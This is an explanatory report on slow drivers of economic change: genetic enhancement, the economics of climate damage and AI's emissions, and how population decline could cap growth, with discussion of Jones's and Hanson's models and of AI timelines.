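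Children can't consent to embryo selection or gene editing. Parents make many other choices for their children without asking them, but few are as hard to undo as a gene edit, which would also pass to later generations. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) worries that parents will have false expectations and treat children as products, and that people with unwanted traits will face more stigma. Ishii wants policymakers to consider banning polygenic selection, with a possible later exception for serious diseases that start late in life.

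The technology may also widen inequality. D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. That advantage is now a few IQ points at most, and wealthy families probably give their children bigger advantages through schooling and inheritance. But the genetic advantage could grow if families use the technology over generations or combine it with gene editing.

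These objections could lead to bans that slow adoption, but inequality could also speed it up. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents to use editing reluctantly because of social pressure. Parents who dislike the idea might still pay for it if they thought their child would otherwise fall behind classmates.

### Enhancing adults

Gene therapy for adults is the only genetic approach that could change the workforce without waiting for children to grow up. If a treatment made existing workers more intelligent, it could change the workforce as fast as clinics could provide it. Bootstrap Bio has considered testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical trials.

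Editing people's cells after birth already works for some diseases. American regulators approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Doctors in Philadelphia later treated a baby with a custom-made therapy that changed a single letter of DNA in his liver cells. But such therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient, and in 2022 a 27-year-old man died of an immune reaction to the virus used to deliver his therapy.

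Changing an adult's intelligence with gene therapy would be much harder than treating a blood disease. The treatment would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons and make many edits in each. Many of the genetic variants that affect intelligence probably act while the brain is developing, so editing them in a 40-year-old might achieve little. Nobody has yet shown that gene therapy can make a healthy adult more intelligent.

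## How fast climate change alters the economy

Genetic engineering changes the workforce slowly because children take about twenty years to grow up. Climate change is also slow, because carbon dioxide builds up over decades and stays in the air for centuries. It has already begun, but economists disagree about whether it has so far reduced the world's output only slightly or by about a fifth.

### Why the climate responds slowly

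About 40% of the carbon dioxide from a coal fire is still in the air after a century, and roughly a fifth after a thousand years. The temperature therefore depends on nearly all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since 1850, about 2.6 trillion tonnes. One year's emissions add about 1.5% to that total, so even a sharp change in emissions barely affects the temperature at first.

The UN Environment Programme compares countries' emissions with their climate goals each year. Its latest summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), estimates that five more years of emissions at the present rate would release about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C.

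The oceans cause a further delay, because they take up about 90% of the extra heat and warm slowly. Scientists track the heat buildup through the energy imbalance, which is the energy the planet takes in minus the energy it gives off. According to IGCC (2026), a yearly update of the main climate indicators, the imbalance has more than doubled in two decades.

If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the surface would keep warming because of the heat already trapped, but the oceans would keep absorbing carbon dioxide from the air. These two effects nearly cancel, so the temperature would stay roughly level. That is why UNEP expects warming to peak around the time emissions reach net zero.

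Ice responds to warming even more slowly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, projected in 2021 that seas would be 15 to 30 centimeters above their level around 2005 by 2050, and 0.3 to 1 meter above it by 2100. Over the next 2,000 years, it expected a rise of 2 to 3 meters if warming stops at 1.5°C and 2 to 6 meters at 2°C.

### How much warming to expect

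Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025 and was adding about 0.27°C a decade, according to IGCC. At that rate, warming would reach about 2°C in 2050 and 3.4°C in 2100.

UNEP expects climate change to slow somewhat. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports UNEP's October estimates of 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep all their pledges. A different UNEP report, published a month earlier, gave roughly 2.6°C for current policies, according to Carrier Management (2026), so the estimates are uncertain by a few tenths of a degree even within UNEP.

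| Path | Warming around 2050 | Warming around 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast cuts from 2020 (IPCC) | 1.6°C | 1.4°C |
| Fastest cuts still possible (UNEP) | 1.7–1.8°C | About 1.5°C |
| Emissions stay near today's level until mid-century (IPCC) | 2.0°C | 2.7°C |
| Emissions roughly double by 2100 (IPCC) | 2.1°C | 3.6°C |

The first path is no longer available. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C.

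### What warming costs

Most estimates of the economic damage from climate change are based on studies of unusually hot years. If India has a hot year and Brazil does not, economists can check whether India's output falls behind Brazil's. *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2024) describes the prevailing estimates as modest. For example, Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus estimate a loss of 1.6% of world output in 2100 if the planet warms by 3°C.

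The long-run damage from a hotter climate depends largely on whether output recovers after a hot year. Suppose a hot year cuts a country's output by 1%. If output recovers as soon as the weather cools, a permanently hotter climate costs the country 1% of its output each year. If each hot year instead lowers output permanently by 1%, the country is about 40% poorer after fifty of them than it would otherwise have been.

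In the 2025 version of their paper, Nath and colleagues find that a hot year depresses output for a long time but not permanently, because countries share technology and so their incomes tend not to keep diverging. They estimate that unchecked warming would reduce world output by 8 to 13%.

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, think that comparing countries misses most of the damage. A warm ocean can bring droughts and storms to many countries in the same year, and comparing those countries leaves out the damage they share. So they measured how world output changed after years when the global temperature was above its trend. Scaled up to 1°C above trend, the drop in output per person peaked at 14% six years later. Extreme heat, drought, wind and rain accounted for about half of the effect.

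In a simulation where the world reaches 3°C of warming in 2100, output is 28% lower in 2050 than it would have been without further warming, and 53% lower in 2100. With the usual country-level estimates, the same model gives a long-run loss of only 9%.

Even if the method is sound, the 53% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 77%. It also relies on a single global temperature record, which usually strays from its trend by only a few tenths of a degree. A few bad years could therefore sway the result, and the simulation has to extrapolate far beyond the observed variation. However, Bilal and Känzig found similar effects in data going back to 1860, and after controlling for recessions and commodity prices.

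Bilal and Känzig's estimate also implies that world output per person would already be about 25% higher if the planet had not warmed between 1960 and 2019. They say people overlooked such a large loss because it built up in small steps, which the ordinary ups and downs of the economy hid.

In *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, Owen and Schneider place the study at the top of the range of published estimates, though they quote a loss of 45% rather than 53%. They mainly object that it fits a single relationship between temperature and output to very different places. They work for an institute that maps regional damage using local temperatures, so they have a stake in the older method, but the objection is fair because a bank or a government can't use a world average to work out which regions will suffer.

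### A retracted estimate

A 2024 study in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues, which is still often cited, predicted that climate change would lower world income by 19% within 26 years and output by 62% by 2100. Critics found that odd figures for Uzbekistan strongly influenced the result. Without them, the estimate was close to those in earlier research. Another critic, Christof Schötz, showed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

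The researchers retracted the paper in December 2025, according to Retraction Watch (2025). They revised their figure from 19% to 17%, but Schötz says the new analysis still doesn't resolve the problems he raised. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), a statement from their institute, says they will submit a new version for peer review. Until a journal accepts one, the 17% figure is best left out of comparisons. The error had already spread before the retraction, because a network of central banks had recently based its climate scenarios on the study, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* describes.

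### Losses as a rate of growth

Forecasts about AI usually give growth per year, while climate studies give a total loss by some date. The conversion is:

cut in yearly growth = −ln(1 − loss) / number of years

The table spreads each loss evenly over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100. Its last column assumes that income per person would otherwise grow by 2% a year, which would make people 4.4 times as rich by 2100. The table's estimate from Mohaddes and Raissi's *Rising Temperatures, Melting Incomes* is for a future with high emissions and little effort to limit warming or adapt to it.

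| Estimate | Loss by 2100 | Cut in yearly growth | Income in 2100, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 1.6% | 0.02 points | 4.3 times |
| Nath and colleagues | 8–13% | 0.1–0.2 points | 3.8–4.1 times |
| Mohaddes and Raissi | Up to 24% | 0.4 points | 3.4 times |
| Bilal and Känzig | 53% | 1.0 points | 2.1 times |

Even on the worst of these estimates, the average person in 2100 is twice as rich as the average person today. But poor, hot countries will probably lose more than the average.

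Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, who expected rapid AI progress to add about one percentage point to American growth by 2050. Warming would cancel out that gain if Bilal and Känzig are right, but only a tenth to a fifth of it if Nath and colleagues are. The comparison is rough because it sets American growth against world losses, and some of the economists had already allowed for climate change in their forecasts.

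At a steady pace, rapid AI would change output by 10% in the late 2030s, based on the economists' figures. Further warming would do so by the mid-2030s on Bilal and Känzig's estimate, in the 2050s on Mohaddes and Raissi's, and in the 2080s at the earliest on that of Nath and colleagues. Climate change could therefore reach that threshold first, but only if Bilal and Känzig's estimate is close to correct or AI has a smaller effect than expected.

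### Decisions come decades before their effects

A coal plant that opens in 2027 may run into the 2060s, and some of its carbon dioxide will still be warming the planet in 3000. In the IPCC's projections above, warming on the paths with the lowest and highest emissions differs by only half a degree around 2050, but by more than two degrees by 2100. The temperature in 2050 would therefore be a poor measure of how much the climate policies of the 2020s mattered.

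Economic losses lag further behind. Bilal and Känzig calculate that about a quarter of the damage from warming up to 2019 was still to come, and would have come even if the temperature had stopped rising that year.

Climate change shows up least in growth figures during the years when governments can still choose a low-emissions path. To follow the lowest path still open, the world would have to cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Carbon Brief reports that countries' pledges would cut them by 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024, but UNEP considers it too early to call this a peak.

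### Tipping points

Some changes could be much faster than the averages suggest. A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. In 2022, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the research and gave these best estimates, most of them with very wide ranges:

| System | Warming that would tip it | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|
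| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C | 10 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C | 50 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 100 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 2,000 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 10,000 years |

The world can therefore cross a tipping point long before most of the damage occurs. Warming this century may make the loss of the Greenland ice sheet inevitable, but the ice would take longer than recorded history to disappear.

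The most worrying exception for the economy is the Atlantic circulation, which carries warm water north. Its collapse would, within a working lifetime, chill northern Europe and shift the rains that tropical farmers depend on. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that this would not happen before 2100. Some later studies put the risk higher, and Armstrong McKay's range for the warming that would trigger a collapse starts at 1.4°C, about the current level.

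Simon Dietz and colleagues estimated in 2021 that accounting for climate tipping points raises the estimated cost of each tonne of emissions by about 25%, with a one in ten chance that it more than doubles. Kokotajlo lists one possible tipping point, a feedback loop of melting permafrost and methane, among the catastrophes that might slow research before AGI arrives.

### AI's own emissions

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that generating electricity for data centers emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Only part of that came from AI. The agency expected the total to reach 300 to 500 million tonnes a year by 2035.

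Those projections may be too low if AI keeps growing at its recent pace. The earlier estimate for chips implies that a billion digital workers in 2028 would need roughly 110 to 240 gigawatts. Generating that power with the world's present mix of power stations would emit 0.4 to 0.95 billion tonnes a year, or up to 1.6% of global emissions. Twenty years at the higher figure would warm the planet by about 0.01°C.

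AI could affect emissions much more through economic growth than through its data centers. If AI made the world economy 25% bigger and nothing else changed, emissions would rise by more than 14 billion tonnes a year, at least fifteen times what the data centers would emit. But a richer economy would probably also get cleaner, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

AI can also help to cut emissions, mostly by making existing equipment waste less. In 2023, Google and American Airlines used AI to predict where planes would leave contrails, the thin clouds that trap heat. On 70 test flights, pilots who steered around those areas made 54% fewer contrails but burned about 2% more fuel. The IEA estimated that widespread use of AI tools like those already available could cut emissions in 2035 by an amount equal to 5% of those from energy. That is several times what the IEA expected data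 centers to emit, but far short of the 45% cut that UNEP's lowest path requires. The IEA also saw no sign that the tools were spreading that fast.

### Does early AI make climate policy less urgent?

Some people who expect advanced AI soon conclude that long-run climate damage matters less than it seems. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a version of the principle behind this view, that people can deal later with risks that strike later. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. Those estimates cover only threats to humanity's survival, so they exclude losses that can be enormous but survivable.

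The economic version of the argument starts from wealth. If AI makes our successors much richer, a dollar of damage will hurt them less than a dollar of climate spending hurts us. Economists express this with a discount rate:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

Here *g* is growth in income per person, *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *ρ* is how much less we care about the future simply because it is later. If *ρ* is 1%, *η* is 1 and growth is 2%, preventing $1,000 of damage in 75 years is worth $105 today. If AI raises growth to 5%, that value falls to $11.

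But this treats the damage as a fixed sum. If warming destroys a given share of output, as assumed in the studies above, a richer world has more to lose. The damage then also grows at the rate *g*, and when *η* is 1 the two effects cancel, so climate policy is worth as much as before. Faster growth weakens the case for acting now only if *η* is above 1, as many economists believe, or if rich societies can protect a larger share of what they own. The effect also depends on who gets richer. In Restrepo's model most income goes to the owners of computing power, who are unlikely to include many of the people most exposed to warming, such as farmers in the Sahel.

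More capable successors might also reverse the warming. Even on UNEP's lowest path, returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $100 a tonne, well below the current cost of filtering the gas from the air, that would cost $32 trillion, more than a quarter of a year's world output. An economy ten times as large, with robots to build the machines, could pay this without much trouble. Returning to 1.5°C from 2.8°C would be much harder. At 200 billion tonnes for each 0.1°C, it would require removing about 2.6 trillion tonnes, as much as people have emitted since 1850.

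Climate scientists are skeptical of relying on carbon removal. According to Common Dreams, UNEP concluded in a September report that even optimistic growth in removal is unlikely to lower the temperature by more than a few tenths of a degree this century. That estimate presumably doesn't account for a billion robots, so people who expect them won't consider it decisive.

AI may also arrive late. If governments put off all emissions cuts until AI could help, and emissions stayed at today's level, the wait would add less than 0.1°C of warming if AI came in 2030. It would add about 0.5°C if it came in 2050, the date from the expert panel, and 1.8°C if it came in 2116. Forecasts of warming also have a much better record than forecasts of AI. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, and 10 matched the warming that followed. The survey date for full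 automation of labor moved by 48 years between consecutive surveys.

Cooling the planet would not bring back extinct species or people who died in heat waves, and a melted ice sheet would take thousands of years to regrow. People could lower the temperature quickly by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put similar particles there and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. But someone would have to keep spraying for as long as carbon dioxide levels stayed high, and the oceans would keep getting more acidic.

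People also might not use a capable AI to address climate change. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even optimists forecast, but emissions are still near their record high, partly because governments and voters have other priorities. Even if an AI designed a perfect machine for removing carbon, someone would have to pay for it, and they would get only a tiny share of the benefit. This makes carbon removal harder to sell than solar power.

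If there is a 50% chance that AI will prevent all future climate damage, the expected benefit of avoiding a tonne of emissions falls by half. Bilal and Känzig cite an average cost of $80 for each tonne that climate policies avoid. Using country-level estimates, they value the damage from a tonne at $149. Half of that is about $75, so the average policy would cost slightly more than the damage it prevented. Their own estimate is $1,207 a tonne, and half of that is still more than seven times the policy's cost. Whether early AI should change climate policy therefore depends as much on the dispute over hot years as on when AI arrives.

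## Population decline and the long record of economic growth

Climate change makes workers less productive, while population decline reduces the number of workers and of people who come up with new ideas. For most of history, the population grew and economic growth sped up. Most projections now show the world's population peaking between the 2050s and the 2080s, so that pattern may not continue.

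### Three eras of growth

The economist Robin Hanson divides human history into three eras: foraging, farming and industry. In each era the world economy grew at a fairly steady rate, which was far higher than in the era before. His rough estimates are:

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
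| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) infers that in a fourth era the economy might double in less than a month, and that the era might last only a year or two. He expects "ems", software copies of scanned human brains, to start this era within the next century or so. If the next speed-up matched the larger of the two in the table, the economy would double every 22 days. If it matched the smaller one, doubling would take nearly three months.

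Two speed-ups are such a small sample that a standard 95% prediction interval calculated from them (on a logarithmic scale) includes a fourth era almost as slow as foraging. Hanson also drew the boundaries between eras after seeing the data, and the figures for foragers rest on guesses about how many people lived in prehistory. The economist Michael Kremer explained much of the same record in 1993 without separate eras. In his account, more people had more ideas, which let the world feed more people. Growth should then stop accelerating once the population stops growing quickly, and recent figures fit that prediction better than a coming leap. By Hanson's count, the world economy has doubled every 20 years on average since 1961, but only every 24 years since 1980.

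Hanson's second argument doesn't depend on history. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he points out that today's factories typically need only a few months to produce goods worth as much as the factories cost to build. The economy can't double that quickly because factories can't make people, but it could if they made artificial workers.

This applies to robots run by today's kind of AI as much as to ems, but it requires extremely fast construction. Suppose half of all robots make other robots, and each new robot starts work six months after the labor that went into it. For the number of robots to double every month, each new one could take only about eight hours of robot labor, including its share of the mining and factory building. Doubling every six months would allow about two months of labor per robot, which is much easier to imagine.

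### When the population will peak

In its main projection, the UN (2024) expects the world population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN projected a decade earlier.

Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population stable in the long run. This number is usually put at 2.1 for rich countries, but it is about 2.2 for the world, partly because more children die young in poor countries. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026), the two economists put world fertility at no more than 2.19 this year, while the UN puts it at 2.23.

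Nobody can measure world fertility that precisely. *Human Extinction* (2025) lists recent estimates from 2.2 to 2.29 and notes that many countries' birth records are incomplete. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say the exact year matters little. Their stronger evidence is that fertility is falling in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied, with no sign of leveling off in any of the 219. Very low fertility has also spread well beyond rich countries. In 2025 the rate was about 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia.

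The population will keep growing for a few decades anyway, because the large generations born earlier are now having children. Projections differ on how long this will last:

| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| UN, main projection | 10.3 billion | Mid-2080s |
| IIASA, central scenario | About 10.2 billion | About 2080 |
| Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick | About 9 billion | About 2056 |
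| UN, low projection | 8.95 billion | 2053 |

The second row comes from the research institute IIASA, whose *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a central scenario in which the population falls to 4.2 billion by 2300. Other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The central scenario assumes that fertility settles at 1.75, which is higher than Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect almost anywhere. They guess that it will be about 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe, and that only very religious societies will sustain 1.8.

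There is little sign so far that fertility will recover, though it might. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where the number of children women have over their lives has fallen low, it has not rebounded. Government incentives can raise births in a given year without changing this lifetime number much, presumably because some parents have their children sooner.

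Groups with many children could eventually reverse the decline. Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, for example, have averaged more than seven children per woman in recent decades. A group of two million that doubled every 25 years would pass eight billion in 300 years, if it kept both its birth rate and its members. Few groups have managed that for so long, and the growth would come too late to affect this century much.

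### Why technology approaches a ceiling

Charles Jones's equation for ideas, which economists also use for research feedback in AI, shows what a shrinking population would do to technology. With people doing all the research, it becomes:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *N*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) treats everyone as a possible source of ideas and asks what happens if the number of people, *N*, keeps falling.

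Suppose the population falls 1% a year, and technology and income per person both initially grow 1% a year. A 1% yearly population decline corresponds to a fertility rate of roughly 1.55 children per woman, close to the current level in Brazil and Mexico.

In the simplest case, *λ* is 1 and ideas never get harder to find, so *β* is 0. The growth rate then falls in step with the population, from 1% in the first year to 0.99% in the second and 0.98% in the third. Even added up over all future years, these growth rates total only 100 percentage points. With compounding, people never become more than 2.7 times as rich as they are now.

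If ideas do get harder to find, the ceiling is lower:

ceiling = (1 + *βg* / (*λη*))^(1/*β*)

Here *g* is the starting growth rate of technology and *η* is the rate at which the population shrinks. In one of the estimates Jones uses, *β* is about 3 when *λ* is 1. With *g* and *η* both at 1%, the ceiling is about 1.59 times today's income (the cube root of 4).

| Years from now | Population | Income if *β* = 0 | Income if *β* = 3 | Yearly growth in income if *β* = 3 |
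|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| 50 | 61% | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.88 | 1.43 | 0.13% |
| 200 | 14% | 2.37 | 1.53 | 0.04% |
| Long run | Approaches 0% | 2.72 | 1.59 | Approaches 0% |

When *β* is 3, half of all the progress people will ever make comes in the first 50 years. Living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

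The ceiling exists because a population that keeps shrinking can supply only a finite amount of human effort. If it shrinks 1% a year, its people will live only as many years in total, over its entire future, as a population held at today's size would live in a century. If the world instead settled at even one billion people, technology would keep improving without limit, though more and more slowly.

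The world could put off the slowdown by having more of its people do research. In 2018 it had roughly nine million full-time researchers, or about one worker in 400. Tripling that share would make up for 110 years of population decline at 1% a year. This seems feasible, since many talented people in poor countries never get the chance to do research, but the share can't rise forever.

Inherited buildings and machines help less. Jones notes that they wear out at 3 to 5% a year or more, while populations shrink at perhaps 1%, so the amount per person wouldn't keep rising. He also finds that if governments raise fertility soon enough, population and living standards can both keep growing, but after a long enough decline even the best policy may not restart growth.

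### Hanson's innovation pause

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by a rougher method in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, apparently written in late 2023. He assumes the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. If the economy shrinks along with the population, innovation would "grind to a halt" and might not restart for many centuries.

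To estimate how much innovation is left, Hanson supposes that the economy keeps growing for 30 years and then starts shrinking. He adds up everything it would produce from then on, and asks how many years a growing economy would take to produce the same amount:

years = *D* × log2(1 + *H*/*D*)

Here *D* is the doubling time of the growing economy, about 24 years, and *H* is the time the shrinking economy takes to halve. A 1% yearly decline gives an *H* of 69 years, so the whole era of decline produces as much innovation as 47 years of ordinary growth. Adding the first 30 years brings the total to 77 years. Hanson's own examples range from 58 years, if fertility falls to 1.05, to 92 years, if it falls only to 1.68.

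His starting date for the decline matters as much as its rate. He expected the population to peak in about 30 years, which is close to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's date of 2056. If the economy kept growing until the UN's projected peak in the mid-2080s, there would be about 30 more years of innovation before the decline began.

The link between population and innovation is also less fixed than the formula implies. A reader commented under the post that with better institutions, a world with a tenth of today's people might innovate more than ours. Hanson answers that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success.

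Hanson saw cheap human-level AI as the solution, provided it arrived before the decline went too far. Machines would then replace the missing people, and the economy would keep growing. But he thought this would be hard to achieve in time, and warned that policies to slow AI would make it harder.

### Hanson's date for human-level AI

Hanson has long expected human-level AI to take a century or more. One reason he gave in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson* was that earlier decades had also produced impressive demonstrations and predictions that human-level AI was near. He also argued that innovation mostly comes in many small steps, so a field that is far from its goal is unlikely to get there in one leap. Experienced researchers, he said, uniformly thought they were not close. He distrusted surveys because people give very different dates when the same question is worded differently.

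Hanson's most recent specific date seems to be a median of 2150, which he gave in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* when GPT-3 and DALL-E were new. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years and offered to bet on it. His main evidence was that human workers earned far more than machines, and that AI's share of income was tiny and rising very slowly. In early 2026, someone who appears to be Hanson declined to give a date in replies to readers on Overcoming Bias and said that AI might make some changes happen sooner.

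Hanson's income test is now evidence against his date of 2150. Li and Bye's figures imply that AI companies take in roughly $200 billion a year, or about 0.2% of world output, while human workers earn about half of world output. AI's share is still tiny, as Hanson said, but it is now rising quickly, because revenue has been growing about fivefold a year. To reach human workers' share only in 2150, AI's share would have to grow by an average of just 5% a year. If it doubled every year, it would get there in about eight years. A glut of chips or disappointing results could slow growth sharply, but a slowdown to 5% would be extraordinary.

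Some of his other reasons have held up better than others. The survey that gave both 2047 and 2116 supports his complaint about wording. Progress has come in many steps, as he expected, but quickly. METR's time horizon grew from two seconds to about a working week in seven years. Experienced researchers no longer agree that human-level AI is far off, since Demis Hassabis and others expect AGI within a few years.

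Hanson's best remaining argument is that people underestimate how many different tasks and settings a worker has to cope with. AI still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and robots are far behind software. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists surging revenue and a mathematics breakthrough among the year's main developments, but also AI's trouble running a business. It gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible. A date of 2150 looks much too late for most office work, but a date after the 2050s is still plausible for machines that can also do every physical job.

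The innovation pause depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives. If human-level AI requires another 120 years of ordinary progress, and only 60 to 90 years' worth remains before the pause, it won't arrive in time. If it takes 25 years, it will arrive before the population peaks in every projection in the table above.

### Scarce workers and scarce researchers

A shrinking workforce gives employers a stronger reason to buy machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tested this in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) by comparing how quickly countries' workforces were aging with how much they used industrial robots. Middle-aged workers do much of the manual work in factories, so employers with fewer of them available should want more robots. Countries that aged faster did install more, and aging alone accounted for about 35% of the differences in robot use between countries. These countries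 also developed more automation technology, so a shortage of workers seems to encourage invention as well as purchases.

South Korea is the most striking case, with fertility of around 0.7 children per woman and more robots per factory worker than any other country. But it also makes a lot of cars and electronics, and those industries use many robots everywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also compared industries, and found that aging increased robot adoption more in those that relied more on middle-aged workers and had more tasks that robots could do.

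Aging can also slow the adoption of AI. New firms may spread it faster than old ones, and Jones cites several studies that link the fall in the number of new American firms to slower workforce growth. Governments also have to pay for more pensions and health care with fewer taxpayers, which leaves less money for research but gives them a reason to welcome artificial workers they can tax.

A labor shortage would affect office work and physical work very differently. If the world's 3.6 billion workers declined by 1% a year, employers would lose 36 million in the first year. At recent growth rates, the chips that run AI agents would add the same number of working hours in less than four months, though only for tasks that AI can do. Replacing those hours in physical work would take about ten million capable robots, nearly 20 times the number of industrial robots that firms installed in 2024.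 Population decline will therefore probably speed up the adoption of robots more than that of office software, which firms already have strong reasons to buy.

Fewer births will hardly slow AI research before 2050, because nearly everyone who will do that research has already been born. The leading laboratories have also been more than doubling their research staff each year, mostly by hiring people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Population decline could seriously delay AI only if human-level AI is still far off when the workforce starts to shrink. In Jones's terms, if human-level AI required technology more than 59% better than today's, a world on the *β* = 3 path in the table would never build it.

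Artificial researchers would remove the ceiling, because the research effort in the equation would no longer depend on the number of people. Even a fixed number of artificial researchers would keep technology improving indefinitely, though more and more slowly. If their number grew 3% a year and *β* were 3, technology could grow 1% a year forever, whatever happened to the human population. This requires AI that can do all of the research, because if some essential part still needed people, the shrinking population would eventually hold back the rest.
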